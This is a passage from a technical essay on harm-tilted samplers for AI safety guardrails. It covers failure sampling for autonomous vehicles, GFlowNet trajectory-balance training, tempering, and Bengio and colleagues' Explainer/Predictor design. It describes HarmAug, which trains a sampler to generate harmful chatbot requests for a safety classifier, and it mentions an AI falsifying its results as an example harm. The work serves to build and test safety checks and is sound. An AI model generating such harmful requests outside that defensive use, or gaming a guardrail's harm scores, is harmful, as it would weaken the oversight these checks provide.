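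An indicator makes the problem worse because it can be zero, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Programmers usually avoid this by replacing zero with a tiny number, but the learned score then depends heavily on the number they choose. If a hypothesis leads to harm in half the simulations, replacing zero with one in a million gives a learned score of 0.001, and replacing it with one in ten billion gives 0.00001.

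The simplest remedy is to average several scores before taking the logarithm. In the valve example, averaging two simulations at a time raises the learned score from 0.01 to 0.07, and averaging ten raises it to 0.46, close to the correct value. This works less well if harm is rare under the hypothesis. When only one outcome in twenty is harmful, all ten simulations show no harm 60% of the time. A separate network could learn to predict the average score, as long as its training minimises the squared error of the score and not of its logarithm.

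Another remedy is to have the sampler draw pairs of a hypothesis and an outcome, such as "this hypothesis, and the valve sticks". The reward for each pair is its plausibility times its harm score. Adding up the rewards of the pairs that share a hypothesis gives the ordinary average again. The sampler has to generate longer objects, but each has a single fixed score.

### Why an indicator gives no direction

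Suppose an untrained sampler draws a thousand hypotheses and none passes the cutoff. They all score zero, so the scores don't show which came closest to predicting harm. The learner can only keep drawing until one passes. If one draw in a million passes, that takes a million draws on average. A probability score has the same defect if every hypothesis predicts one definite outcome, because the probability of harm is then always 0 or 1, which makes the score an indicator.

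Engineers have studied this problem in failure sampling, which searches for the ways a simulated vehicle or aircraft is likely to crash. The sampler produces a disturbance, which is a series of sensor errors, gusts or other disruptions during a run. A probability model gives the disturbance's plausibility p, and a simulator determines whether the system fails. The sampler has the same harm-tilted target, with a harm score of 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, but it draws disturbances instead of the hypotheses a safety check would draw.

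### Smoothing the edge of failure

Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, replace the hard condition with a smooth one. They measure how far each run stays from failure, for example the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian. At a distance Δ from failure, the score, apart from a constant factor, is

s = exp(−Δ² / 2ε)

This score equals 1 for a failure and falls towards zero as the distance grows. A near-miss now scores higher than a wide miss, and the slope gives a learner the direction in which to change the disturbance. The number ε sets the width of the slope, and values between 0.01 and 0.1 worked well in the experiments.

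The slope also fills part of the sample with near-misses. In one illustration, a single quantity follows a standard bell curve, and the system fails when that quantity goes beyond 5 in either direction. With ε at 0.1, the smoothed target is highest at about 4.5, just short of failure, and only about 8% of perfect draws would be failures. With ε at 0.01, about half would be. Discarding the near-misses wastes computing time but does not distort the rest, because every failure still has the same score.

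The tests covered a pendulum balanced by a neural network, a car approaching a pedestrian at a crossing, and a lunar lander with noisy instruments. The sampler was Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a Markov chain method that uses the slope of the target distribution to take long steps, run as 10 to 30 separate chains. The baselines were plain random simulation and Particle Gibbs, a Markov chain method that does not use slopes. Failures made up 98% of the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo draws for the pendulum (0.3% for the better baseline), 78% for the car (17%) and 16% for the lander (0.024%).

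The smoothed search also found more kinds of failure. The baselines produced only collisions in which sensor noise misled the car. The smoothed search also produced collisions in which the pedestrian changed course, including some where the pedestrian walked into a car that had already stopped. But Delecki and colleagues did not have a complete list of failure modes, so they could not say what fraction they had found. Their measure of coverage, which runs from 0 to 1, was 0.75 for the pendulum, 0.21 for the lander and only 0.02 for the car, all far above the baselines' figures.

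A smooth harm score guides each chain towards a nearby failure, which may not be the one that matters. It does not ensure that the chains start near every kind of harm. The lander had several isolated failure modes, so a separate optimisation method had to choose the chains' starting points.

### Raising the threshold in stages

Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, avoid the need for slopes. They train a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a realistic sample remains. The network also takes a number as input, the desired distance from failure. Training proceeds in stages:

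1. Draw disturbances from the plain probability model, simulate them and record how close each run came to failure.
2. Set a threshold that a fixed share of the runs, usually half, meet or beat, and train the network on the results.
3. Ask the network for disturbances at various distances between the current threshold and actual failure, then simulate these too.
4. Tighten the threshold to match the new runs, train on all stored runs that came close enough, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

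Every stage gives the network something to learn from, even if no run has failed yet. Asking the network for distances beyond the threshold speeds up the search. In a two-dimensional test problem where failures had a probability of 0.000035, reaching them by halving the range of disturbances at each stage would take about 15 stages. The network took about four stages with the distance as an input and eight without it.

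After the first batch, however, the stages select disturbances only by how close they come to failure. The published algorithm does not correct for plausibility, so its selection rule does not ensure that the final samples match the target. Delecki and colleagues had to check the match afterwards, against about 1,000 failures from very long runs of random simulation. For the lunar lander, those runs took 2 billion simulations and 520 days of computing, whereas the network trained on 100,000 simulations.

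The other test systems were a pendulum, a car at an intersection and the ground-collision autopilot of an F-16 fighter jet, whose disturbance consists of 1,200 numbers. One baseline was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits bell curves (here two) to the runs closest to failure. The other, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to find a likely failure. Coverage is the share of true failures with at least one generated sample nearby. The diffusion model had the best coverage on every problem, with 0.84 on the two-dimensional one. Both baselines stayed below 0.5 on the two-dimensional problem, the pendulum and the lander. The two-dimensional problem and the pendulum each have two mirror-image failure modes, so a method that finds only one cannot get much above 0.5.

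Even for the lander and the F-16, more than 66% of the diffusion model's samples were failures. Adaptive stress testing also produced many failures on some problems, but they tended to be copies of a single event. So a high rate of harmful samples is poor evidence that a sampler has found the different ways harm can happen.

### Searching by severity

Dawson and Fan tested an open-ended score in simulations of robot search teams, drone formations and power grids. Their method alternates between sampling conditions that make a design perform badly and sampling designs that handle those conditions. One baseline optimised the design against randomly chosen conditions, and the other used gradient descent to look for the worst conditions.

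For each method, Dawson and Fan compared the severity of the predicted failures with the severity of outcomes in 100,000 random test cases. On the drone and power-grid problems, the final design appeared to have repaired every failure predicted by both baselines, but the random tests still contained a long tail of bad outcomes. The severity-weighted samples predicted the worst cases correctly. Dawson and Fan conclude that sampling gives a more diverse and representative set of failures than optimisation. But their main comparison measures how bad the worst cases are, and they don't report how many failure modes each method found. A sampler could do well on this comparison by finding the most severe kind of failure while missing several milder ones.

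### When one kind of harm fills the sample

A safety check has to consider several kinds of harm, but adding their scores can make the sampler rarely draw explanations of an unlikely but serious one. Suppose a chemical plant has a 5% risk of a minor spill and a 0.1% risk of an explosion. With a summed score, a perfect sampler draws explanations of the explosion about 2% of the time and explanations of the spill the rest of the time. Including the spill's score also lowers the 1/Z ceiling. An explanation that makes an explosion certain but rules out a spill becomes 1,000 times as frequent under a score for explosions alone, but only about 20 times as frequent under the sum.

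Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how uneven such risks can be. They simulated a car approaching a four-way intersection while a second vehicle arrives from one of the four roads. Sensor noise sometimes causes the car to collide with the other vehicle. They ran more than 700 million simulations for the rarest case alone, and found collisions were about 500 times more common when the other vehicle came from the north than when it came from the south.

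They trained a separate diffusion model for each direction, using staged thresholds, and compared it with the cross-entropy method. In the table, the combined share is the fraction of collisions that would come from each direction if all four were equally common. The last column shows results for a faster version of the sampler, from a later paper.

| Other vehicle comes from | Probability of collision | Combined share | Coverage, cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, fast version |
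|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 0.00076 | 86.7% | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| East | 0.000093 | 10.6% | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| West | 0.000022 | 2.5% | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| South | 0.0000015 | 0.2% | no collisions found | 0.80 | 0.74 |

Separate models made the rarest direction one of the better covered ones, but more than half of the true collisions from the west had no generated sample nearby.

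In the later paper, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) first tried a single model for all four directions. Collisions from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model missed the others. Better training would have helped only partly, because even if all four directions were equally common, a perfect sampler of the combined target would produce a collision from the south only once in about 600 draws. A shared threshold probably made the problem worse, because most of the runs closest to failure would also have been from the north.

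They then compressed each 1,000-step sampler into a one-step network so that a car could use it while driving. This cut the time to draw 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds. For collisions from the north, the share of samples that were real collisions rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. They suggest that the fast version concentrates on a smaller set of likely failures. They describe its coverage in the other three directions as close to the original's, although it fell from 0.78 to 0.58 for collisions from the east.

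Even so, a planner that used the fast samplers to avoid predicted collisions crashed 11 times in 130,000 simulations, compared with 29 for the standard controller. Both controllers performed poorly overall, failing to reach their destination in time in about 86% of runs.

A single network for sampling hypotheses could handle separate harm scores by taking the kind of harm as an input, much as the networks of Goliński and colleagues take a description of the function to average. It would have to learn which hypotheses are plausible only once, but its training examples would have to include enough of each kind of harm, and staged training would need a separate threshold for each. Separate networks keep a common harm from crowding out a rare one, but they take more compute to train. The four intersection models took between 16 and 90 hours each. Another option is to divide each score by its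 own predictive harm before adding them up, which gives every kind of harm an equal share of the draws. But that requires a good estimate of how likely the rare harm is, which is hard to get before the sampler has found the explanations that predict it.

All these methods need a list of the kinds of harm, and they dedicate no draws to a kind that is missing from it. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) proposes a method for rare engineering failures that needs no such list. The method trains several samplers together and penalises them for overlapping, so that they spread out over different failure regions. It needs neither earlier examples of failure nor knowledge of where the failures lie. But the penalty favours any sort of difference, so if the method were applied to hypotheses, it might separate ten versions of the same accident before it found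 a second kind.

### From disturbances to explanations

Failure sampling starts with a simulator that everyone accepts. Dawson and Fan point out that their method can find only failures that the simulator models, and that it needs to know how probable each disturbance is. A safety check that samples hypotheses is meant to test the simulator itself. In the reactor example, an engineer could feed thousands of temperature errors into a standard model of the plant and never find hypothesis E, because the second reaction is not in the model. It also takes much more work to calculate the plausibility of a hypothesis than the probability of sensor noise.

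The smooth distance to failure carries over only in part. Many hypotheses about the reactor predict a peak pressure, so a score could rise as that pressure approaches the vessel's limit. A staged search could then move from slightly narrowed pipes to badly blocked ones. The score would help little in finding the second reaction, because gradually worsening the pipes doesn't lead to it. For some harms, there is no obvious distance to measure. For example, there may be no hypothesis halfway between an AI system reporting its results honestly and falsifying them.

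The disturbances are numerical, like the unknowns in the experiments of Goliński and colleagues, and a small change in the numbers usually changes the run only a little. But adding or removing one cause in an explanation can turn a harmless prediction into a catastrophic one. The gradient method of Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer requires a differentiable simulator, so it does not apply directly to explanations. Staged thresholds do not need gradients and would be easier to transfer, provided the harm score can rank hypotheses below the cutoff.

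## Training the sampler step by step

A GFlowNet learns to sample from a target by drawing hypotheses and comparing its probability of drawing each one with the reward that hypothesis earns. *Trajectory balance* (2022) introduced the loss usually used for this comparison. Earlier losses compared neighbouring stages of construction, so information about the final reward spread slowly back through a long series of steps. Trajectory balance makes the comparison over a whole path at once, which suits harm scores because they can usually be calculated only for a complete explanation.

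### From an action to a reward

One training step for the harm-tilted target goes as follows:

1. Choose a proposed action and the evidence about the situation.
2. Build a hypothesis piece by piece. At each stage the network gives a probability to every piece it could add, and the program picks one at random according to those probabilities.
3. Compute the prior, the likelihood and the harm score of the finished hypothesis, and add up their logarithms to get the log reward.
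4. Calculate the loss, which measures the mismatch between the reward and the probability of the path.
5. Adjust the network's parameters slightly to reduce the loss, then start again.

The reward is therefore R(h) = prior × likelihood × s(h). Programs use logarithms because a product of many small probabilities can be too small for a computer to store.

### The trajectory balance loss

For a path that ends in hypothesis h, the loss is

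[log K + log F(path) − log R(h) − log B(path)]²

F(path) is the probability that the network takes this path, which is the product of the probabilities of its steps. K is a single trainable number that estimates the total reward of all hypotheses. B(path) is the probability that taking the finished hypothesis apart at random, one piece at a time, would retrace the path backwards.

B(path) matters when several paths lead to the same hypothesis. An explanation that combines five separate faults can be built in 120 orders. Without B(path), the network would learn to produce it 120 times too often, and complicated explanations would far outnumber simple ones in its samples. The designer can let the network learn the backward probabilities or make every removal equally likely. If the hypothesis is a text written from left to right, only one path leads to it, so B(path) is 1 and can be dropped.

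If the loss is zero on every path, then on every path

K × F(path) = R(h) × B(path)

Next, we add up both sides over all paths that end in h. The left side becomes K times the probability that the network produces h. The right side becomes R(h), because the probabilities of all the ways of taking h apart add up to 1. The network therefore produces h with probability R(h) / K. These probabilities must add up to 1 over all hypotheses, so K equals the total reward. The network samples in proportion to prior × likelihood × s, which is the same as sampling in proportion to p × s.

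### One update on the reactor

Suppose a network builds each of the five reactor hypotheses in at most two choices. It first chooses no fault (A), an equipment fault or a chemical fault. It then narrows an equipment fault to narrowed pipes (B) or a faulty thermometer (D), and a chemical fault to an impurity (C) or a second reaction (E). An untrained network is equally likely to choose each option at each step, so it draws A a third of the time and each of the others a sixth of the time.

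Say it draws D. For illustration, let D have a prior of 0.007 and give the plant's records a likelihood of 7 × 10⁻⁷. Its harm score is 0.9, so its reward is 4.41 × 10⁻⁹. Let K start at 10⁻⁷. There is only one path to D, so the B term drops out. With natural logarithms, the quantity inside the square is

log K + log(1/3) + log(1/2) − log R = −16.12 − 1.10 − 0.69 + 19.24 = 1.33

and the loss is 1.33², or about 1.77. The positive sign means that K times the path probability is too large, so the update reduces both. With a step size of 0.05 for the scores behind the network's choices and 0.25 for log K, one step of gradient descent lowers K to 5.1 × 10⁻⁸ and the probability of D from 16.7% to 14.2%. The loss on this path falls to 0.26.

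But D should make up 23.3% of the draws, so the update moved its probability in the wrong direction. This happened because K started at more than five times its correct value of 1.891 × 10⁻⁸, which made every hypothesis look too frequent. With the correct K, drawing D at 16.7% would give −0.34 inside the square, and the update would make D more frequent. Whitammer and colleagues found that using a larger step size for K than for the rest of the network helped.

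### What the constant hides

The correct K in this example is one millionth of the predictive harm of 0.01891. The factor of one millionth is the posterior's normalising constant, the sum of prior × likelihood over all hypotheses. Training does not require its value, because it multiplies every reward equally and so changes K but not the sampling probabilities. Deleu (2024), in *Generative Flow Networks*, used GFlowNets in this way to approximate posteriors over causal graphs, which are far too numerous to sum over.

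A plain posterior sampler trained with the same loss would learn a K equal to the normalising constant. Dividing the tilted sampler's K by the plain sampler's K would then give the predictive harm. However, this estimate can be wrong even when the training loss is low. Suppose the tilted network has almost stopped choosing chemical faults. It can bring the loss to zero on the other three hypotheses by drawing A 10%, B 40% and D 50% of the time and setting K to 8.81 × 10⁻⁹. The estimated predictive harm is then 0.88%, less than half the correct figure, and the network almost never draws C, which contributes more to the harm than any other hypothesis. The loss on the path to C would be enormous, but training on the network's own draws almost never computes it. The proof requires zero loss on all paths, including those the network almost never takes.

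### One network for many actions

Each action has its own harm scores and so its own target. Suppose the AI could also pump more coolant through the reactor, which might burst narrowed pipes. If the risk of this action is 30% under B and 0.05% under every other hypothesis, then B should get 98% of the draws, compared with 18.5% when the action is heating. A network that did not receive the action as an input would learn the geometric mean of each hypothesis's scores across the actions, as it does with noisy scores. It would treat C as a 1.4% risk, although C's risk is 40% for heating and 0.05% for the coolant.

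The network therefore needs both the action and the evidence as inputs, and K must also depend on the action. *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to handle this. The first trains a model to predict log K from the inputs. The second removes K from the loss by drawing several hypotheses for a single action, computing log R(h) + log B(path) − log F(path) for each, and using the variance of these values as the loss. A perfect sampler would give log K every time, so the variance would be zero.

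The network's knowledge of plausibility carries over from one action to the next because the evidence stays the same. The network can also produce explanations for an action it has never seen. If it has trained on heating the reactor by 5 and by 20 degrees, it may do well at 10. But the proof doesn't cover untrained actions, and a safety check is most useful when an AI proposes something unusual.

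### Starting from a trained posterior sampler

A network trained from scratch has to learn what a coherent explanation looks like, which explanations fit the evidence, and which predict harm. If a plain posterior sampler already exists, a developer can copy it and train the copy to learn only the tilt. Venkatraman and colleagues propose a loss for this, called relative trajectory balance. In the notation used here it is

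[log K + log F_tilted(path) − log F_plain(path) − log s(h)]²

F_plain is the probability that the plain sampler, which stays fixed, gives to the same path. It replaces the prior and the likelihood, so training needs only the harm score. If the loss is zero on all paths, summing over the paths to h shows that the copy samples h in proportion to the plain sampler's probability of h times s. K then equals the predictive harm directly, provided the plain sampler is accurate. *Solving Bayesian inverse problems with diffusion priors and off-policy RL* (2025) derives this loss from ordinary trajectory balance by using the plain sampler's probability times the score as the reward.

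The copy starts with the same probabilities as the original. In the reactor example, it draws A 90% of the time and E once in 10,000 draws, so early training includes few examples of the dangerous hypotheses. Venkatraman and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on its own draws may not discover every mode, and their loss can also be used with examples from other sources.

Training the tilted copy for longer would not correct errors it inherits from the plain sampler. Suppose the plain sampler has learned to draw D 0.001% of the time, when the posterior probability is 0.49%. Even with zero loss, the tilted copy would draw D only once in about 1,600 draws, instead of once in 4.3. Relative trajectory balance can therefore increase how often rare explanations are drawn, but it can't correct for the plain sampler badly underestimating their probability. Explanations underestimated in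 this way are among the missing modes that worry Bengio. Ordinary trajectory balance avoids this error because it calculates D's prior and likelihood instead of relying on the plain sampler's estimate. A developer could combine the two methods by starting from the copy and training it with the ordinary loss, but would then have to calculate the prior and likelihood of every hypothesis.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested relative trajectory balance on diffusion models. In one experiment, the plain sampler produced handwritten digits of all kinds, and each image's score was the highest probability a classifier gave to any even digit. The target was again plausibility times a score. A reinforcement learning method that maximized only the score reached almost perfect scores but lost variety. Two methods that steer the generator with an approximate slope of the score kept the variety, but their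 typical score was only about 0.3. Relative trajectory balance reached 0.83 with similar variety.

Another of their experiments is closer to explaining evidence. A language model received the first three sentences of a five-sentence story and had to write the fourth so that it led to a given ending. The plain sampler measured how plausible the fourth sentence was, and the score was the probability a second language model gave to the ending. After training on 1,000 stories, the sampler got 0.156 for similarity to the original sentence. The same model without this training got 0.092 when prompted with the beginning and the ending, and conventional training on 50,000 stories gave 0.182. These are modest gains on a small task, and similarity to one original sentence does not show whether the sampler found other sentences that could have led to the same ending.

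Later work has used the loss for other purposes. For example, *Posterior Inference with Diffusion Models for High-dimensional Black-box Optimization* (2025) uses it to adapt a diffusion model to a reward in optimisation problems.

### Steering the plain sampler as it draws

Twisted sequential Monte Carlo leaves the plain sampler unchanged and steers its output while the hypotheses are being built. It builds many hypotheses in parallel, say 100, one piece at a time. For each unfinished hypothesis, a learned "twist function" estimates the average harm score of the complete hypotheses that the plain sampler would make from it. After each piece is added, the method copies the unfinished hypotheses with high estimates and drops many with low ones. Weights on the finished hypotheses correct for errors in the estimates.

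In the reactor example, hypotheses that start with no fault have an average harm score of 0.1%, compared with 10.6% for those that start with an equipment fault and 40% for those that start with a chemical fault. Out of 100 unfinished hypotheses, the plain sampler starts about 90 with no fault, 7 or 8 with an equipment fault and 2 or 3 with a chemical fault. With accurate estimates, the copying step changes these numbers to about 5, 42 and 53, as the tilted target requires.

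But the method can copy only hypotheses that the plain sampler has proposed. In about 8% of batches, none of the 100 hypotheses starts with a chemical fault, so neither C nor E can appear. The method also inherits the plain sampler's errors, as relative trajectory balance does. It must generate a batch of hypotheses for every action, whereas a trained GFlowNet can draw them one at a time.

### A working sampler for harmful text

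Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *HarmAug*, trained a GFlowNet on nearly the same product, although it samples harmful requests to a chatbot and not explanations of evidence. They wanted more training examples for a small safety classifier, a model that flags such requests, and the GFlowNet was one of the methods they compared. Its reward for a text x is

R(x) = (probability that x is harmful)^(1/0.1) × (reference likelihood of x)^(1/1.0)

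The first factor is the harm score, which comes from Llama-Guard-3, a large safety classifier. Raising it to the tenth power strongly favours the texts that the classifier scores highest. The second factor is the plausibility score, which is the probability that GPT-2, a small language model, gives to the text after fine-tuning on similar examples. This factor keeps the text natural.

The sampler started as a copy of this reference model and was trained with trajectory balance for 50,000 steps of 64 samples, or 3.2 million samples. About half came from the current network and half from a replay buffer. Since each text can be built in only one way and the likelihood has an exponent of 1, the loss is the same as relative trajectory balance with GPT-2 as the plain sampler.

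Lee and colleagues then drew 100,000 texts from the finished sampler and added them to the small classifier's training data. The table shows average F1 and AUPRC on four benchmarks, and higher is better for both. F1 combines the share of harmful cases the classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. AUPRC summarises how these two shares trade off across all alarm thresholds.

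| Extra training data | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7274 | 0.7962 |
| GFlowNet samples | 0.7276 | 0.8050 |
| Existing examples with words swapped, added or deleted | 0.7133 | 0.8161 |
| The HarmAug method | 0.7357 | 0.8362 |

The GFlowNet's samples left F1 unchanged and improved AUPRC less than simple word edits did. The result is disappointing, but it tests the sampler's coverage only indirectly, because new kinds of harmful text add little to a classifier that already recognises them.

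In a further experiment, the harm score depended on how another language model responded to the text. Lee and colleagues sampled five responses and averaged the logarithms of their scores, which gives too little weight to a text that only sometimes leads to a harmful response. Most texts earned very little reward, and the GFlowNet kept producing a few kinds of text, a problem called mode collapse. Lee and colleagues therefore trained the network again on high-reward samples collected during training.

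### The Explainer

A harm-tilted sampler could also suggest explanations to a separate system that estimates how probable they are. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues divide the work this way. Their Explainer proposes a few unobserved statements, and a separate Predictor estimates the probability of each. The Explainer can also arrange the statements in a chain or graph that sets the order in which the Predictor considers them. The Predictor draws a truth value for each statement and answers the question given those values. The final answer is the average over several such rounds.

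The proposed statements also train the Predictor to judge facts that nobody has observed directly. When a question involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include a statement about whether that claim is true. For example, if an engineer wrote in the reactor's log that the thermometer was accurate, a question about that entry would require a statement about whether the thermometer really was accurate. This rule could therefore bring up hypothesis D without any weighting for harm, but it would not bring up the second reaction in E if nobody had mentioned one.

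The Explainer proposes statements without deciding whether they are true, so training it to look for harm would change which possibilities the Predictor considers but need not change the overall estimate. Suppose it proposes "the thermometer reads low and the reactor is already too hot". The Predictor gives this a probability of 0.0049, and puts the risk of rupture at 0.90 if it is true and 0.0146 if it is false. The weighted average is 0.0189, the same predictive harm as before. A guardrail that looks for the worst plausible case could also use the 0.90, but it should calculate both branches rather than draw truth values at random, because a random draw would come up "true" only about once in 200 rounds.

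### Does training on harm break Requirement 3.36?

Bengio and colleagues do not want the effects of the Predictor's answers to influence what it answers. Their Requirement 3.36 therefore forbids training to favour one version of the Predictor over another because of the effects of releasing its answers, whether those effects have already happened, are only predicted or are wanted by somebody. It is not obvious whether training an Explainer to find explanations that predict harm would break this rule.

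There is a good case that this training would not break the rule. The rule covers the consequences of the Predictor's answers, but the harm score in the reactor example is about the consequences of heating a reactor. The score comes from a fixed set of data, and nothing that happens after deployment affects it. Bengio and colleagues say that the rule allows training on questions about consequences, including harmful ones. The harm-tilted target is the answer to one such question, namely what was probably true if heating the reactor led to a rupture. An Explainer trained to match that answer gets no extra reward for making a rupture more or less likely.

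The opposing argument starts from the close connection between the two components. Bengio and colleagues generally count the average over the Explainer's statements as part of the Predictor's answer, and the same statements shape the Predictor's training. The action under review may also be the release of the Predictor's own answer. In that case, the harm score is a predicted consequence of deploying that answer, and the rule explicitly mentions such consequences. The Predictor may also supply the harm score, so if the reward reached the Predictor's parameters, training could increase the reward by making the Predictor exaggerate the harm.

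Bengio and colleagues suggest that one way to satisfy the rule is to learn explanations from past data alone and stop predictions about the future from influencing them. Harm-tilted training departs from this method because it lets such predictions influence which explanations the Explainer learns to propose. Under Requirement 5.4, a stricter condition, training must treat alike any futures that could be exchanged without changing the past or the prior probabilities. The mix of training questions must respect the same symmetry, so training an Explainer only on ruptures fails this condition by treating one future differently from the others.

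Much depends on whether the harm-trained network takes part in the Predictor's training. If developers train it separately, after the Predictor is finished, and send no signal back, it cannot favour one Predictor over another, so Requirement 3.36 appears to be satisfied. The guardrail could then use the network openly, since the design allows explicit, audited safety criteria at deployment. However, the Predictor would not be trained on the catastrophic explanations that the network finds. A harm-trained Explainer that takes part in the Predictor's training is much harder to reconcile with the symmetry condition.

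Another option is to train the Explainer to explain any outcome it is given, whether a rupture or an uneventful day, and to ask it about harm only at run time. If it explained ruptures perfectly, it would sample from the harm-tilted target even though its training reward never favoured harm. Whether this meets the symmetry condition would depend on how developers choose the outcomes, and Bengio and colleagues concede that the condition is hard to test from a system's behaviour. The Explainer would get less practice on rare disasters than a network trained only on harm.

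## Tempering: how sharply the sampler prefers some hypotheses

In the reactor example, a perfect harm-tilted sampler draws the impurity (C) a hundred times as often as the second reaction (E), because C's product of plausibility and harm is a hundred times larger. Tempering strengthens or weakens such preferences by raising the target, or one of its factors, to a power. The general tempered target is proportional to

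p(h)^a × s(h)^b

The odds between two hypotheses equal the ratio of their plausibilities raised to the power a, times the ratio of their harm scores raised to the power b. Setting both exponents to 1 gives the ordinary harm-tilted target, while setting a to 1 and b to 0 gives the plain posterior. An exponent above 1 exaggerates differences, and an exponent below 1 shrinks them. The term "tempering" comes from physics, where the temperature corresponds to one divided by the exponent, so a high temperature gives a flat target and a low temperature gives a sharp one.

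### Tempering the product, the harm or the plausibility

A developer can temper the whole product (a and b equal), the harm score alone (a stays at 1) or plausibility alone (b stays at 1). The table shows how each choice affects the five reactor hypotheses.

| Target | a | b | A | B | C | D | Draws per appearance of E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untempered | 1 | 1 | 4.8% | 18.5% | 52.9% | 23.3% | 189 |
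| Product squared | 2 | 2 | 0.6% | 9.2% | 75.5% | 14.7% | 13,250 |
| Square root of product | 0.5 | 0.5 | 11.3% | 22.3% | 37.7% | 25.0% | 27 |
| Harm squared | 1 | 2 | 0.01% | 2.1% | 48.5% | 48.1% | 82 |
| Harm to the tenth power | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 94.3% | 18 |
| Plausibility squared | 2 | 1 | 61.1% | 18.5% | 18.8% | 1.6% | 133,000 |
| Square root of plausibility | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6% | 8.8% | 42.0% | 41.9% | 15 |

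Squaring the product raises C to 75% and makes E even rarer than under the plain posterior, where it appears once in 10,000 draws. A developer who sharpens the target to concentrate on danger can therefore miss the most dangerous hypothesis entirely. Taking the square root instead makes E more common, at about one in 27 draws, and raises A, the harmless explanation, to 11%.

Raising only the harm exponent favours hypotheses that are nearly certain to cause harm. At b = 2, C and the faulty thermometer (D) are about equally common. At b = 10, D makes up 94% of the draws and C falls to 0.1%, although C contributes more to the predictive harm than any other hypothesis. A high exponent also magnifies mistakes in the harm score. If a judge gives D a score of 0.8 when it should be 0.9, D's weight falls by 11% in the untempered target and by 69% at b = 10.

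Squaring the plausibility largely cancels the tilt and brings A back to 61%. Taking its square root makes E more common than it is under any other target in the table, but also has the most serious side effects, described below.

Reinforcement learning can temper the harm score without anyone choosing an exponent explicitly. Suppose a developer trains a copy of the plain posterior sampler to earn a reward R(h), minus a penalty for drifting away from the original. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a derivation of the best possible result, which in the notation used here is proportional to

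p(h) × exp(R(h) / β)

If the reward is the logarithm of the harm score, this equals p × s^(1/β), so a β of 1 gives the ordinary harm-tilted target and a β of 0.5 gives b = 2. If the developer instead uses the harm score itself as the reward, the result is p × exp(s/β). With β at 1, A would still make up 88% of the draws, because the exponential of a number between 0 and 1 varies by a factor of less than three. With β at 0.1, D would make up 90%.

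### One cautious hypothesis or many catastrophes

The right exponents depend on how the guardrail will use the draws. The bound in Proposition 3.3 uses only the cautious hypothesis, the one with the largest product. A sampler meant to find that hypothesis should have a and b equal and high. At a power of 6, C already accounts for 99% of the draws. This explains why Bengio and colleagues suggest a low temperature for finding a cautious hypothesis.

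The credible-set bound in Proposition 4.5 requires the most harmful hypothesis among those that are plausible enough. With α at 0.001, the credible set for the reactor contains A, B, C and D but not E, so the guardrail should find D and put the risk at 90%. Sharpening the whole product would lead it to C and a risk of 40%. Sharpening the harm score alone leads it to D at b = 10, but when b is above about 37, E becomes more common than D, because a high enough harm exponent favours the highest score almost regardless of plausibility.

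A guardrail that has to find several different catastrophes needs a flatter target. In the reactor example, flattening reduces precision only slightly. With importance weights that undo the tempering, 100 draws from the square-root target estimate averages about as precisely as 88 untempered draws, and the tempered draws include E seven times as often.

No single setting serves both purposes. In *HarmAug*, Lee and colleagues found it hard to balance the harm and plausibility exponents.

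### Splitting a hypothesis changes its share

Tempering the plausibility also makes the target depend on how finely someone has described the possibilities. Suppose again that a chemist splits C into ten equally plausible variants, which changes nothing about the plant and leaves their combined share of the untempered target the same. When the product is squared, each variant has a hundredth of C's former weight, so the ten together have a tenth of it. Their combined share drops from 75% to 24%, and D becomes the most common hypothesis. Under the square root, their combined share rises from 38% to 66%.

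Splitting a hypothesis into n equal variants multiplies its total weight by n^(1−a), where a is the plausibility exponent, so the weight stays the same only if a = 1. Changing the harm exponent b doesn't affect this factor, because every variant keeps the same harm score. This is a good reason to keep a = 1 and adjust only b, unless the hypotheses have some natural level of detail.

### Crowding by implausible hypotheses

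The same effect limits how far flattening can go. Suppose the reactor example also includes a million far-fetched hypotheses, each with a posterior of one in a billion and a harm score of 1. Together they have a posterior of 0.001 and account for about 5% of the untempered draws.

The square root of one in a billion is about 0.00003. A million such weights add up to about 32, while the original five hypotheses have a combined weight of 0.15, so the far-fetched hypotheses make up more than 99% of the draws. The square root was supposed to make E more common, but E now appears once in about 3,200 draws, compared with once in 199 without tempering. Taking the square root of the whole product crowds out the original hypotheses to nearly the same degree, and 100 draws are then worth less than one untempered draw for estimating averages.

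Milder flattening helps only a little. A plausibility exponent of 0.9 gives the far-fetched hypotheses 22% of the draws, and 0.8 gives them 60%. With the harm exponent at 1, no choice of a makes E appear more often than about once in 139 draws. Raising the harm exponent to b = 10, with the plausibility untempered, increases the far-fetched hypotheses' share from 5% to 36%, because they all have the highest possible harm score.

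A realistic space of explanations could contain infinitely many hypotheses. Suppose that with each extra bit of description, the number of hypotheses grows by half while the prior of each one halves. The total prior at each length then falls by a quarter per bit, so the sum over all lengths is finite. If the sampler uses the square root of the prior instead, the weight of each hypothesis falls by only about 29% per bit. The total weight at each length then rises by about 6% per bit, and the sum is infinite. If all these hypotheses fit the evidence equally well and predict the same harm, no target distribution exists. A program with a length limit would still run, but it would mostly produce explanations near that limit.

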